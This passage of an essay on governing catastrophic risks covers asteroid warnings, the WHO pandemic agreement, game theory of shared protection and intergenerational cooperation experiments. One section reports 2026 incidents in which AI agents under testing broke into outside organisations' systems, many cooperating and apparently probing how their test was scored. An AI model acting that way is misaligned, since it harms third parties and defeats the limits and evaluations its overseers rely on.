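### Is uncertainty the real problem?

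Wiener argues that for rare catastrophes, the inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act in advance than uncertainty, which is where many defences of precaution start.

Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of 5 a year for 20 years. There is a 1-in-10 chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does damage of 60 a year. If it is safe, the total gain is 100. If it is dangerous and the government can withdraw it after a year, the loss is 55. If it is dangerous and the government cannot withdraw it, the loss is 1,100. The expected value of allowing it is then

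- with withdrawal: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 55 = 84.5
- without withdrawal: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,100 = −20

The odds are known and identical in both cases, so the difference between them comes entirely from the ability to correct a mistake, as Wiener's argument implies. But uncertainty about the odds still matters, especially when the technology can't be withdrawn. If officials can withdraw it, allowing it is worthwhile at any chance of danger below about 65%, so they could disagree widely about the probability and still approve it. Without that option the limit falls to 1 in 12, or about 8%, and a modest disagreement about the probability could determine whether they approve it.

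Rental electric scooters are an example of an uncertain but survivable risk. When they spread through cities in the late 2010s, nobody knew how many people they would injure. Britain allowed trials in selected towns from 2020. Paris licensed them, then removed them in 2023 after residents voted against them. Waiting for evidence was sensible because the authorities could reverse their decisions.

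Learning from experience requires more than surviving the harm. The harm must also show up quickly and be small enough to tolerate. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, damaged around 10,000 children before doctors identified the cause and companies withdrew it. Governments learned from the disaster and demanded stricter drug testing, but testing beforehand would have been far better. Asbestos was harder to learn from because the cancers it caused appeared decades after exposure. Many ordinary policies deal with harms that don't meet these conditions, and existential risks are the extreme case.

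The impact of a 10 km asteroid is well understood, but there would be no recovering from it. A government therefore has to act beforehand rather than wait to learn from an impact, which supports Wiener. How much it should spend still depends on how likely an impact is. Because such impacts are so rare, an ordinary expected-value calculation might justify telescopes but not a permanent fleet of interceptors.

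Scientists can sometimes also learn about a final catastrophe without suffering one. As Wiener noted in 2005, past asteroid collisions and climate shifts left evidence that researchers can study, whereas a particle accelerator accident that destroyed the Earth would have no precedent. Engineered pandemics fall in between because natural outbreaks are only a partial guide to them.

### What policymakers expect

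Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, asked people who work on such problems how well governments handle them. They interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Some were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. Others came from civil society groups and private companies. All had roles covering AI or biotechnology. The interviewers used open questions about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years and the obstacles to governing them, then grouped recurring ideas in the transcripts into four themes:

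- *Scepticism*: interviewees widely thought existing arrangements inadequate.
- *Realism*: they saw competition between states, short-term incentives and lack of time as serious obstacles.
- *Influence*: they thought individuals could still improve policy, especially by shaping how colleagues talked about an issue before political positions hardened.
- *Governance outside government*: several placed more hope in scientific norms, industry standards, funders and financial institutions than in governments.

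Several interviewees, including one at an AI company, described a system that reacts to events. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 appeared, a senior adviser said that the United States had rethought threats to its territory only after the September 11 attacks, and feared that it would rethink pandemic preparedness only after a disaster. "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious," the adviser said, adding that by then it would be too late.

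The interviews also contain evidence that reform can happen without a disaster. One interviewee persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on one aspect of catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member of Congress did not really understand or care about the issue. Other obstacles were mundane. A health official who asks a treasury for "preparedness" money has to say what the return will be, which is hard without a standard definition of preparedness. Nathan and Hyams conclude that some neglect is almost accidental and fairly easy to remedy, while neglect caused by military or economic competition is much harder to change.

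Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people, too few to represent policymakers in general, and do not claim otherwise. They began with trusted contacts and asked for introductions, which gave them access to senior people but may have favoured those already interested in the subject. Not all the interviewees worked directly on catastrophic threats, and none were recruited for expertise in nuclear weapons or asteroids. The interviews began before the pandemic and continued after it started, so later participants had a disaster fresh in mind. The interviewees' expectations are useful evidence of how policymakers see their work, but weaker evidence of what causes reform.

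### Asteroids as a test case

A better test is whether governments have ever acted after a warning event, meaning a smaller disaster or near miss that shows a larger one is possible. The most encouraging example is the systematic search for asteroids, which the United States has funded since the 1990s even though no impact in modern times has killed large numbers of people.

The scientific case for tracking asteroids came before the policy. In 1980 a team that included the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed the Earth, and astronomers discovered it only after its closest approach. Congress asked NASA to study the problem, and a NASA working group proposed a survey in 1992. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks comparable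 in size to the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least 1 km wide within ten years, which it met slightly late.

The search for dangerous asteroids was cheap by government standards, and NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year on it in 2009. The budget had already begun to rise when a 19-metre asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured some 1,500 people, and it reached about $40 million the next year. A larger object had flattened about 80 million trees in Siberia in 1908, but the area was so remote that the event had little effect on policy. In 2022, in the first test of deflection, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

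Warning events therefore partly substituted for experience. Conditions for acting on them were unusually favourable. The physics was not in dispute, the search for asteroids threatened no industry, and one country could supply much of the protection by itself. Governments could also watch the comet hit an uninhabited planet, whereas a harmless demonstration of a pandemic is hard to arrange. Even so, progress slowed when the task became more expensive. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half.

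Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system in early 2025. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. In late January its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a voluntary group endorsed by the United Nations, issues a formal notice. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had ever recorded, and later fell to 0.004%.

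The rise was less ominous than it looked. Suppose observations show only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1 million km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. With further observations, the line usually shrinks until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. A system that waited for certainty would have avoided this false alarm, but it would leave much less time to respond to a real threat.

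Detecting a dangerous asteroid is easier than deciding what to do about it. Wiener and Hamilton note that no global body has authority to decide on a deflection, that states have no duty to collect or share impact data, and that a state whose deflection attempt went wrong would be liable for damage on the ground. Governments might therefore have good forecasts of an impact but no agreement on how to respond.

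### Covid-19 and the pandemic agreement

Covid-19 was both a disaster, with about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the World Health Organization's (WHO) estimate, and a warning of something worse. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a new pandemic treaty, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025.

The agreement commits countries to strengthen surveillance and prevention. It also sets up an exchange in which countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers aim to provide the WHO with 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

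The agreement is still not in force in late 2026. Countries must adopt an annex on the exchange of pathogens and products before they can sign, and negotiators had set May 2026 as the target for adopting it. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement. The United States, which withdrew from the WHO in January 2026, took no part in the final negotiations. More modest amendments to the existing International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, creating a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency".

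Funding followed the familiar pattern of rising in a crisis and then falling. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international finance. The Pandemic Fund, launched that November, began with about $2 billion in total. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that all international health aid fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025. Much of the 2021 aid was emergency spending that was bound to end, but aid in 2025 was also well below its 2024 level, mainly because of American cuts. In August 2025 the US government also began winding down about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers had produced fastest against Covid-19.

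An earlier and much smaller outbreak led to a more useful reform. After the coronavirus disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. It used this power in early 2020 to expand testing faster than most countries. The reform was specific and needed only one government to adopt it, while a worldwide agreement needs consent from countries that drew different lessons from the same pandemic.

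### The AI break-ins of 2026

The most recent warning events involve AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covered Anthropic's separate disclosure of break-ins dating back to April.

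Official inquiries were under way within months. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened one. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had confirmed a wider investigation. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the incident should not be credited with both inquiries. By early October the inquiries had produced no new binding rules. The quicker responses were voluntary, including pauses in training by the companies and an accord at the White House.

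It is too early to say whether these incidents will have a lasting effect, and people disagree about what they imply about larger dangers. The incidents show that agents can cooperate on a serious attack outside the limits set for them, a possibility many people had regarded as speculative. But the damage was limited, and METR thought the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Someone worried about AI can treat the episode as a small version of a catastrophe, while a sceptic can point out that people discovered it and brought it under control.

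### When warnings mislead

Psychologists have found the same ambiguity in experiments on near misses. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), found that people who had escaped harm by luck often felt safer and became less willing to protect themselves. Reminding them how close they had come to harm could counteract this. A government that wants to learn from a near miss therefore has to investigate how close it came to disaster, because a good outcome alone is misleading.

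Complacency can also follow a warning that proves exaggerated. In 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu, which turned out to be milder than many governments had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated only about 6 million people. The following year the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO for causing unjustified fear. Wiener and Hamilton raise a similar concern about asteroid alerts that astronomers later revise. Ordering the vaccine may still have been reasonable given the evidence then available, but officials who remember the criticism could hesitate next time.

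People can stop acting on even a warning they once took seriously. The economist Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that purchases of flood insurance in American communities rose by 9% in the year after a flood, then returned to their earlier level within about nine years, although the risk of another flood had not fallen. If catastrophes are centuries apart, protection that depends on memory will almost always have lapsed before the next one.

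The opposite failure is to react quickly and badly. In *Risk Regulation and Future Learning*, Wiener (2017) warns that hasty responses to a vivid crisis can produce unwise regulation. In *Security, policy and legal challenges of planetary defense*, Johnson (2025) expects that an asteroid threat would bring misinformation, public distrust, and pressure for bold and immediate steps. He recommends preparing while the threat is still hypothetical. Warnings can also distort priorities between hazards. Infectious diseases produce outbreaks of every size, which gives governments many chances to notice them. A hazard with no small version may attract little money, however dangerous it is.

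Governments can reduce these problems by deciding beforehand what a warning will trigger. The asteroid network had set its 1% threshold long before anyone discovered 2024 YR4, so astronomers did not have to argue about whether to issue a warning while the odds were climbing. A threshold is harder to set for AI or engineered pathogens because nobody has a comparable probability to measure. An observable event, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside system during a test, could serve as the trigger instead, if officials agree in advance who must report it and what happens next.

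## Why countries under-provide protection that everyone shares

Even if governments agree in advance on how they will respond to a warning, each can still hope that another will pay for the response. How much this matters depends on how countries' efforts combine. One country's spacecraft might save everyone from an asteroid, but if any country fails to contain a disease, the disease can spread again in all the others.

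### Four ways of supplying protection

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine into a total. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses this idea to explain which kinds of international cooperation succeed. Suppose three countries make efforts of 1, 4 and 7. The world gets 12 units of protection if efforts add up, 1 if the smallest effort sets the level for everyone, and 7 if only the largest effort counts. Other protection requires mutual restraint, with every country refraining from something dangerous.

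| Type of supply | Familiar example | Existential risk it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of efforts | cutting greenhouse gas emissions | extreme climate change |
| Weakest link | eradicating a disease | escape of an engineered pathogen |
| Single best effort | inventing a vaccine | asteroid impact |
| Mutual restraint | not testing nuclear weapons | nuclear war |

Most of these problems don't fit neatly into one category. Emissions cuts add up because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. But countries could also try solar geoengineering, which means putting reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet. As Barrett told Alicia Gorecki in *Scott Barrett is Not Hopeful About Climate Change, But He is Determined*, this would be cheap enough for one country to do alone. The difficulty would then be deciding who may set the global temperature.

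Asteroid deflection depends on the best single effort, but it also requires restraint if someone could misuse the deflection system. Preventing nuclear war requires restraint from all nine nuclear-armed states. Recovery after a nuclear war might depend on the best single effort, since one surviving country with working farms and industry could be enough to rebuild.

Protection against engineered pandemics is harder to classify. A new vaccine is a best-effort good, while laboratory safety looks like a weakest-link one. Suppose 19 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen, and a twentieth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one release is about 11.7%. Halving the risk at the worst laboratory reduces this to 6.8%, while halving it at all 19 others reduces it only to 10.9%. But if all 20 were equally risky, halving the risk at any of them would help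 equally, and overall safety would depend on something much closer to the sum of their efforts. The classification therefore depends on how risk is distributed among laboratories, which governments may not know.

People disagree most about whose efforts determine safety when the risk comes from advanced AI. If any developer of a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe, all of them must show restraint, or at least the least careful must take adequate care. If the safest developer's systems could protect everyone from the others, that developer's efforts would matter more. Nobody knows which of these will turn out to be true.

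### Cooperation and coordination

Game theorists use payoff tables to show why some of these goods are harder to supply than others. In the first table, a country that contributes loses 3, and both countries, A and B, gain 2 each. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B contributes | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

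If country B contributes, country A gets 1 by contributing and 2 by free riding. If B does not contribute, A gets −1 by contributing and 0 by doing nothing. Whatever B does, A does better by not contributing, and B is in the same position. So neither contributes, and each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got if both had contributed.

In the second table, a contribution still costs 3, but each country gets a benefit of 4 if both contribute and no benefit otherwise.

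| Coordination game | B contributes | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A does not | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to contribute, A's best choice is now to contribute too. Mutual contribution is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no country can gain by changing only its own decision. Mutual inaction is another, because a country that contributed alone would lose 3. Each country needs to be confident that the other will contribute, but once both are, neither has a reason to cheat.

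Barrett told Gorecki that countries are good at coordination and very bad at voluntary cooperation. He thinks the Paris Agreement on climate change depends on voluntary cooperation, because countries choose their own pledges and nobody punishes them for falling short.

### Smallpox

Eradication is a weakest-link good, so it should resemble the second table. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett 2004) defines elimination as controlling a disease well enough to prevent epidemics in one area, and eradication as eliminating it everywhere. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, other countries had to keep vaccinating in case it returned, so a country gained most from eliminating it if every other country did too.

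The campaign against smallpox was also cheap. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, estimates that it cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, and that international donors paid $98 million of the total and countries where the disease was endemic paid $200 million. Every 26 days, the United States now saves as much as it contributed to the whole campaign, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

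Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the worldwide ratio of benefits to costs for smallpox eradication above 400 to 1, so any country that received more than 0.25% of the benefits would have come out ahead by paying for the entire campaign. Free riding should not have been a serious problem, yet the campaign struggled to raise money. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, drawing on Barrett's work, attributes the difficulty partly to free riding among the donors. Countries had strong incentives to coordinate, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, but Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable.

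Later campaigns show the harm a weakest link can do. Barrett points out that eradication succeeds or fails in the place with the least favourable conditions, which for polio in 2004 might have been the Nigerian state of Kano. Kano had suspended polio vaccination in 2003 because of rumours about the vaccine, and the virus then spread to countries that had been free of it. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* notes that most eradication efforts have failed. The main exception besides smallpox is rinderpest, a cattle disease. Barrett's explanation, in a 2003 paper, is that eradication generally needs strong international institutions.

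Smallpox was also easier to deal with than most existential risks because the work came to an end. Countries could then stop vaccinating and keep the savings. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have to stay safe every year, so the spending never ends and no such savings follow. Even eradication left a need for restraint, because the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus and most people born since the campaign have no immunity to it.

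### How trade changed the ozone problem

Barrett was a doctoral student in London when he read that governments had agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. This surprised him because protecting the ozone layer looked like a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country would benefit from a thicker ozone layer whether or not it gave up CFCs itself.

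The negotiators changed the incentives by restricting trade in CFCs between members of the treaty and countries outside it. If the restriction lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 when only one of them joins, the first table becomes the second. A country that expects the other to join now prefers to join as well.

Still, if no country has joined, none has a reason to join alone. The treaty therefore took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound alone. Rich countries also paid into a fund that covered poor countries' costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

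The trade restrictions also had to be credible, since they would reduce members' trade as well as outsiders'. Once most countries had joined the treaty, an outsider would lose most of its market while a member would lose little. Such a threat may therefore fail at the start, when there are few members, and work well later.

Barrett does not think governments can simply copy the Montreal Protocol for climate change. CFCs were a small group of chemicals that manufacturers could develop substitutes for, whereas nearly everything countries trade takes energy to make. He prefers separate agreements for particular gases and industries, such as the Kigali Amendment to the protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. *Earth stewardship* describes a more general approach proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, in which countries in a climate agreement would give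 each other trade benefits that outsiders could not get.

### When the threat comes from nature

A catastrophe with a known threshold can enforce cooperation without trade measures. Barrett (2013) shows why in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, using an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90% chance of losing it all. If nobody paid, each player ended up with €4 on average, but if everyone paid €2 every round, each was certain to keep €20.

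Only half of the ten groups reached €120. Barrett blames the rules, which did not allow players to communicate, and argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one of six countries refused to join, the other five could pay €84 between them, leaving €36 for the outsider to pay. The outsider would be just willing to do so, because it would keep €4 for certain, the same amount it could expect on average if it let the catastrophe happen. The five members would keep €23.20 each. The outsider could have kept €20 by joining, so it has no reason to stay out.

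This argument holds only if everyone knows that the threshold is €120. If nobody knows the threshold, no single contribution is clearly decisive. Each one makes the catastrophe slightly less likely, but most of that benefit goes to other people, so contributors face a prisoner's dilemma again.

Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about how much prevention is needed to avoid it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups could still coordinate when they did not know the size of the loss. This suggests that, for existential risk, disagreement about whether a disaster would kill a billion people or everyone may be less of an obstacle to cooperation than disagreement about how much prevention is enough.

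### Testing threshold uncertainty

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a second experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, which tested how precisely players need to know the threshold. Fifty groups of ten players took part, with ten groups playing each of five versions of the game. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. For every chip contributed, each player in the group received €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players each proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

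With a threshold of 150, the group needed all 100 cheap chips and 50 expensive ones. When players knew only the range in which the threshold lay, each additional chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by 1 divided by the width of that range. An expensive chip was therefore worth €15 divided by that width, plus €0.05, to the player who bought it.

| Threshold | Value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
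| --- | --- | --- |
| exactly 150 | decisive if it is the 150th | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The chip was worth its price only in the version with the narrowest range, which was also the only uncertain version in which any group succeeded. This strongly supports the theory, because a small change in the width of the range made a large difference at the predicted point. Later work describes the narrowest version as uncertainty "within 10%" of the threshold, but the range was a tenth as wide as the widest one. Its ends were only about 3% from the midpoint, which is a very demanding standard of precision.

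Real governments meet repeatedly, and their knowledge may improve along the way. Hurlstone, White and Newell built both features into a version of the Milinski game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). They recruited staff and students at the University of Western Australia to play in 40 groups of six. Each player started with $40, contributed over ten rounds, and lost 90% of what they had left if the group missed the threshold. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges in rounds 1 and 6.

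Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, with every value equally likely. At the start of round 6, ten of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156, and another ten received one that narrowed it to $108–$132.

| Version | Average total contribution | Success at a threshold of $120 | Success adjusted for chance |
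| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known threshold | $119.00 | 90% | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout | $101.40 | 30% | 42% |
| Wide warning | $109.40 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrow warning | $124.20 | 70% | 61% |

The third column shows how many groups contributed at least $120, the average threshold in every version. The last column takes into account that the threshold in the uncertain versions might be higher or lower.

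The incentives explain most of the pattern. Consider a player with $20 left in a group that has contributed $120. Contributing another dollar costs the player 55 cents on average, because a player who holds on to it has an even chance of keeping all of it or only 10 cents. The contribution reduces the player's expected loss by 7.5 cents if the range is $0 to $240, by 25 cents after the wide warning, and by 75 cents after the narrow one. A selfish player would therefore gain from contributing the extra dollar only after the narrow warning.

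The difference between 90% and 30% was statistically significant, but the improvement from 30% to 70% was not (p = 0.179). Seven groups succeeded instead of three, which could fairly easily be chance. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game (p = 0.002), so it seems to have changed behaviour, though its effect on success remains uncertain.

Even among the groups that received the narrow warning, only two of ten raised the $132 needed to avoid catastrophe for certain. Each player could have paid $22 to reach that total and kept $18. If each had paid $20 instead, the group would have faced an even chance of catastrophe, and each player would have kept $11 on average.

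### Why countries may ignore the expert

The players in Perth had no reason to doubt the warning, because the experimenters controlled the threshold. Governments, however, usually have to decide whether to believe an expert who may want something from them. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) named this problem after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. A later version, *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026), models how countries can ignore warnings for rational reasons.

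In the model, *n* countries each benefit from an activity that contributes to a public bad, such as pollution, that harms them all. An expert knows how severe the harm is, but the countries cannot check what the expert says. Each country cares about its own losses, while the expert cares about the total.

Suppose ten countries know that a given amount of pollution harms each of them by between 1 and 10, and an expert discovers that the true figure is 1. The total harm is then 10, so the expert would like each country to act as if its own harm were 10, and could achieve this by persuading them that the true figure is 10. If the true figure is higher, the expert has even more reason to say 10. The countries therefore expect to hear 10 whatever the truth is, and learn nothing from hearing it.

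In general, warnings convey no information if

n ≥ φ(b) / φ(a),

where φ(a) and φ(b) are the lowest and highest harm per country that the countries think possible. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so warnings can fail in smaller groups too. If every value from 1 to 10 is equally likely, the average is 5.5, and a stricter version of the result shows that six countries are enough. With only two countries, an expert who knew that the harm was 1 would want them to act as if it were 2. Claiming 10 would make them cut back too much, so a reassuring message might be believable.

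In the model, warnings are more likely to fail when countries think the range of possible harm is narrow. With about 195 countries, the range no longer counts as narrow if the worst case is more than 195 times as bad as the mildest, and estimates of some existential risks differ by more than that. Colo and Pommey therefore advise experts to admit how uncertain they are and to address small groups of decision-makers rather than the public, though neither step guarantees that anyone will believe the experts.

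Some of the model's assumptions are hard to accept in practice. It assumes a single expert voice and no reputations, so an expert can exaggerate without losing credibility later. It also assumes that countries cannot check the evidence for themselves, so it does not fit asteroids such as 2024 YR4, whose orbit any country with a good telescope could confirm. It fits better where the evidence comes from complex computer models or secret intelligence.

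The empirical support is also indirect. Colo and Pommey cite studies in which audiences judged experts mainly by whether they seemed to share the audience's interests. That is consistent with the model, but people might distrust an expert with different interests for simpler reasons. A better test would be whether trust falls as the number of contributors rises. The model predicts that it does, while explanations based on inattention or political bias do not.

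### Are states like the players?

These experimental results may not apply to states, because the players were students playing for $40. Governments answer to voters and industries, have decades to negotiate, and can punish each other in ways the players could not. Playing repeated rounds does seem to help. After adjustment for chance, groups facing wide uncertainty succeeded 42% of the time in the ten-round game and almost never in the single-round game, although the two games differed in other ways.

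Inequality between states can also make cooperation harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which the software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players contributed nothing. The rich players kept contributing much less afterward, but groups did much better when players could make pledges, because the rich could signal that they would compensate the poor. Pledges were less reliable in Hurlstone's own results, where contributions fell further short of pledges as the threshold became more uncertain.

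We can therefore infer little about governments from the exact percentages. The finding that uncertainty about a threshold weakens cooperation is more credible, because it follows from the incentives and appears in games with different rules. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) makes a separate argument consistent with this finding, that climate tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action.

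A more serious objection is that a few powerful countries can often act without the rest. The United States can pay for most asteroid detection, and together with Russia it owns nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. Agreements among a few countries may also bring in others. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) note in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* that many people read the joint announcement on emissions by the United States and China this way. Power helps less with weakest-link goods. A rich country can offer money and expertise to a laboratory abroad, but it cannot easily make the staff follow the rules.

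Some protection is also worth providing even if a country acts alone. A country that receives 4% of the world's benefit gains from acting alone if the total benefit is more than 25 times the cost. In 1988, a US government assessment estimated that if the United States alone made the cuts in the original Montreal Protocol, it would gain about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. Those cuts halved CFCs and froze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals. This suggests that the protocol's trade measures did less to secure American participation than to persuade other countries to join.

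*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) argues, for similar reasons, that scholars exaggerate the problem of free riding. Many climate policies bring private benefits such as cleaner air, countries differ in how much they value action, and early efforts make later ones cheaper. If enough countries start, others may follow without the threat of punishment. The obstacle is then that too few countries have a reason to start. Solar power fits this description well, since its price fell as early adopters bought more of it.

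How well Hale's argument applies to existential risk depends on the kind of protection. Disease surveillance catches ordinary outbreaks every year, so a health ministry can justify it without mentioning extinction. A sealed refuge that could keep a few thousand people alive after a global catastrophe has almost no everyday use, so it would probably be harder to fund than the smallpox campaign, which had trouble raising money even though it paid for itself within weeks.

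## Protection whose benefits go to later generations

Most of the people who might benefit from preventing extinction, for example with a sealed refuge, do not exist yet. This makes such protection a transgenerational public good as well as a global one. Countries that free ride on each other can negotiate, offer money or restrict trade with outsiders, but later generations cannot share the cost, offer anything in return, vote for the politicians who decide, or punish a generation that neglected them. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, use this lack of a voice as one argument for a new body in New Zealand to oversee extreme risks.

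### One country's share

If a country has 4% of the world's people and a measure protects everyone equally, the country receives 4% of the benefit to people alive now. If nine later generations of the same size also benefit, its living citizens receive only 0.4% of the total. A government that cared only about its living citizens would fund the measure on its own if the total benefit were more than 250 times the cost, compared with 25 times if there were no later generations to consider.

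Benefits to later generations make under-provision more harmful without necessarily making it more likely. If a measure costs a country 5 and is worth 100 worldwide to each generation, but only 4 to the country's living citizens, the government refuses it however many generations would benefit. The world loses a net 95 if one generation would have benefited and 995 if ten would have. Under-provision does become more likely when the benefits arrive late. For example, people alive today would gain only satisfaction from deflecting an asteroid that would hit in 150 years.

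The 0.4% also leaves out the country's own descendants, who would receive another 3.6% of the benefits. A government that valued them as highly as its present voters would again count 4%. Concern for one's own descendants could therefore solve the problem between generations but leave the problem between countries, since 96% of the later beneficiaries in the example are foreigners. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people made more sustainable choices when future members of their own group would benefit and more selfish ones when outsiders would. In one experiment, the groups were Japanese and Chinese nationals.

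The living can sometimes pass the cost of protection on to the later generations who benefit from it. A government can borrow to build a defence and leave future taxpayers to repay the debt. The philosopher John Broome has proposed a similar approach to climate policy, in which the present generation would cut emissions and compensate itself by leaving behind less of other kinds of wealth. This could remove much of the present generation's sacrifice. But the living would set the terms alone, and nothing stops them from borrowing for their own consumption instead, which would leave later generations with the debt and no added protection.

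### Experiments with successive generations

Researchers can't recruit people from the future, so they have groups of strangers play in sequence, with each group's choices determining what the next one receives. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes one version, the intergenerational goods game. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

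Of the 18 pools that had a second generation, only four survived to reach it. Two reached the third generation and none the fourth. Yet 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units.

Arithmetic explains much of this failure. If each player independently has a 68% chance of showing restraint, all five will do so only 15% of the time (0.68^5). Hauser and colleagues then had players vote, with everyone receiving the median of the five proposals, so three restrained players were enough. That change alone would raise the chance of success to about 81%. Voting also increased the share of restrained players to 88%, perhaps because nobody had to fear holding back while others took the maximum. At that level of restraint, the chance of success is about 99%. In the experiment, all 20 pools survived in every generation.

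The vote worked well only when it bound everyone. In another version, three players followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate longer games, and only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players. They liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emissions targets only for richer countries. The partial vote is the better model of existential risk because no vote can bind a country that refuses to take part.

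Peer punishment does not need a central authority, which makes it a more realistic option between countries. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) tested it on 420 students at two German universities. Each sequence had four groups of three. Members of the first group received €10 each and decided how much to pay into a group account that gave them nothing back. If they paid in at least €15 in total, the next group received €10 each and faced the same choice. Otherwise the game ended and later groups got nothing. The fourth group made no decision and received €5 each if the third had paid enough. In roughly half of the sequences, players could also spend €1 to take €3 from a member of their own group, up to twice per person.

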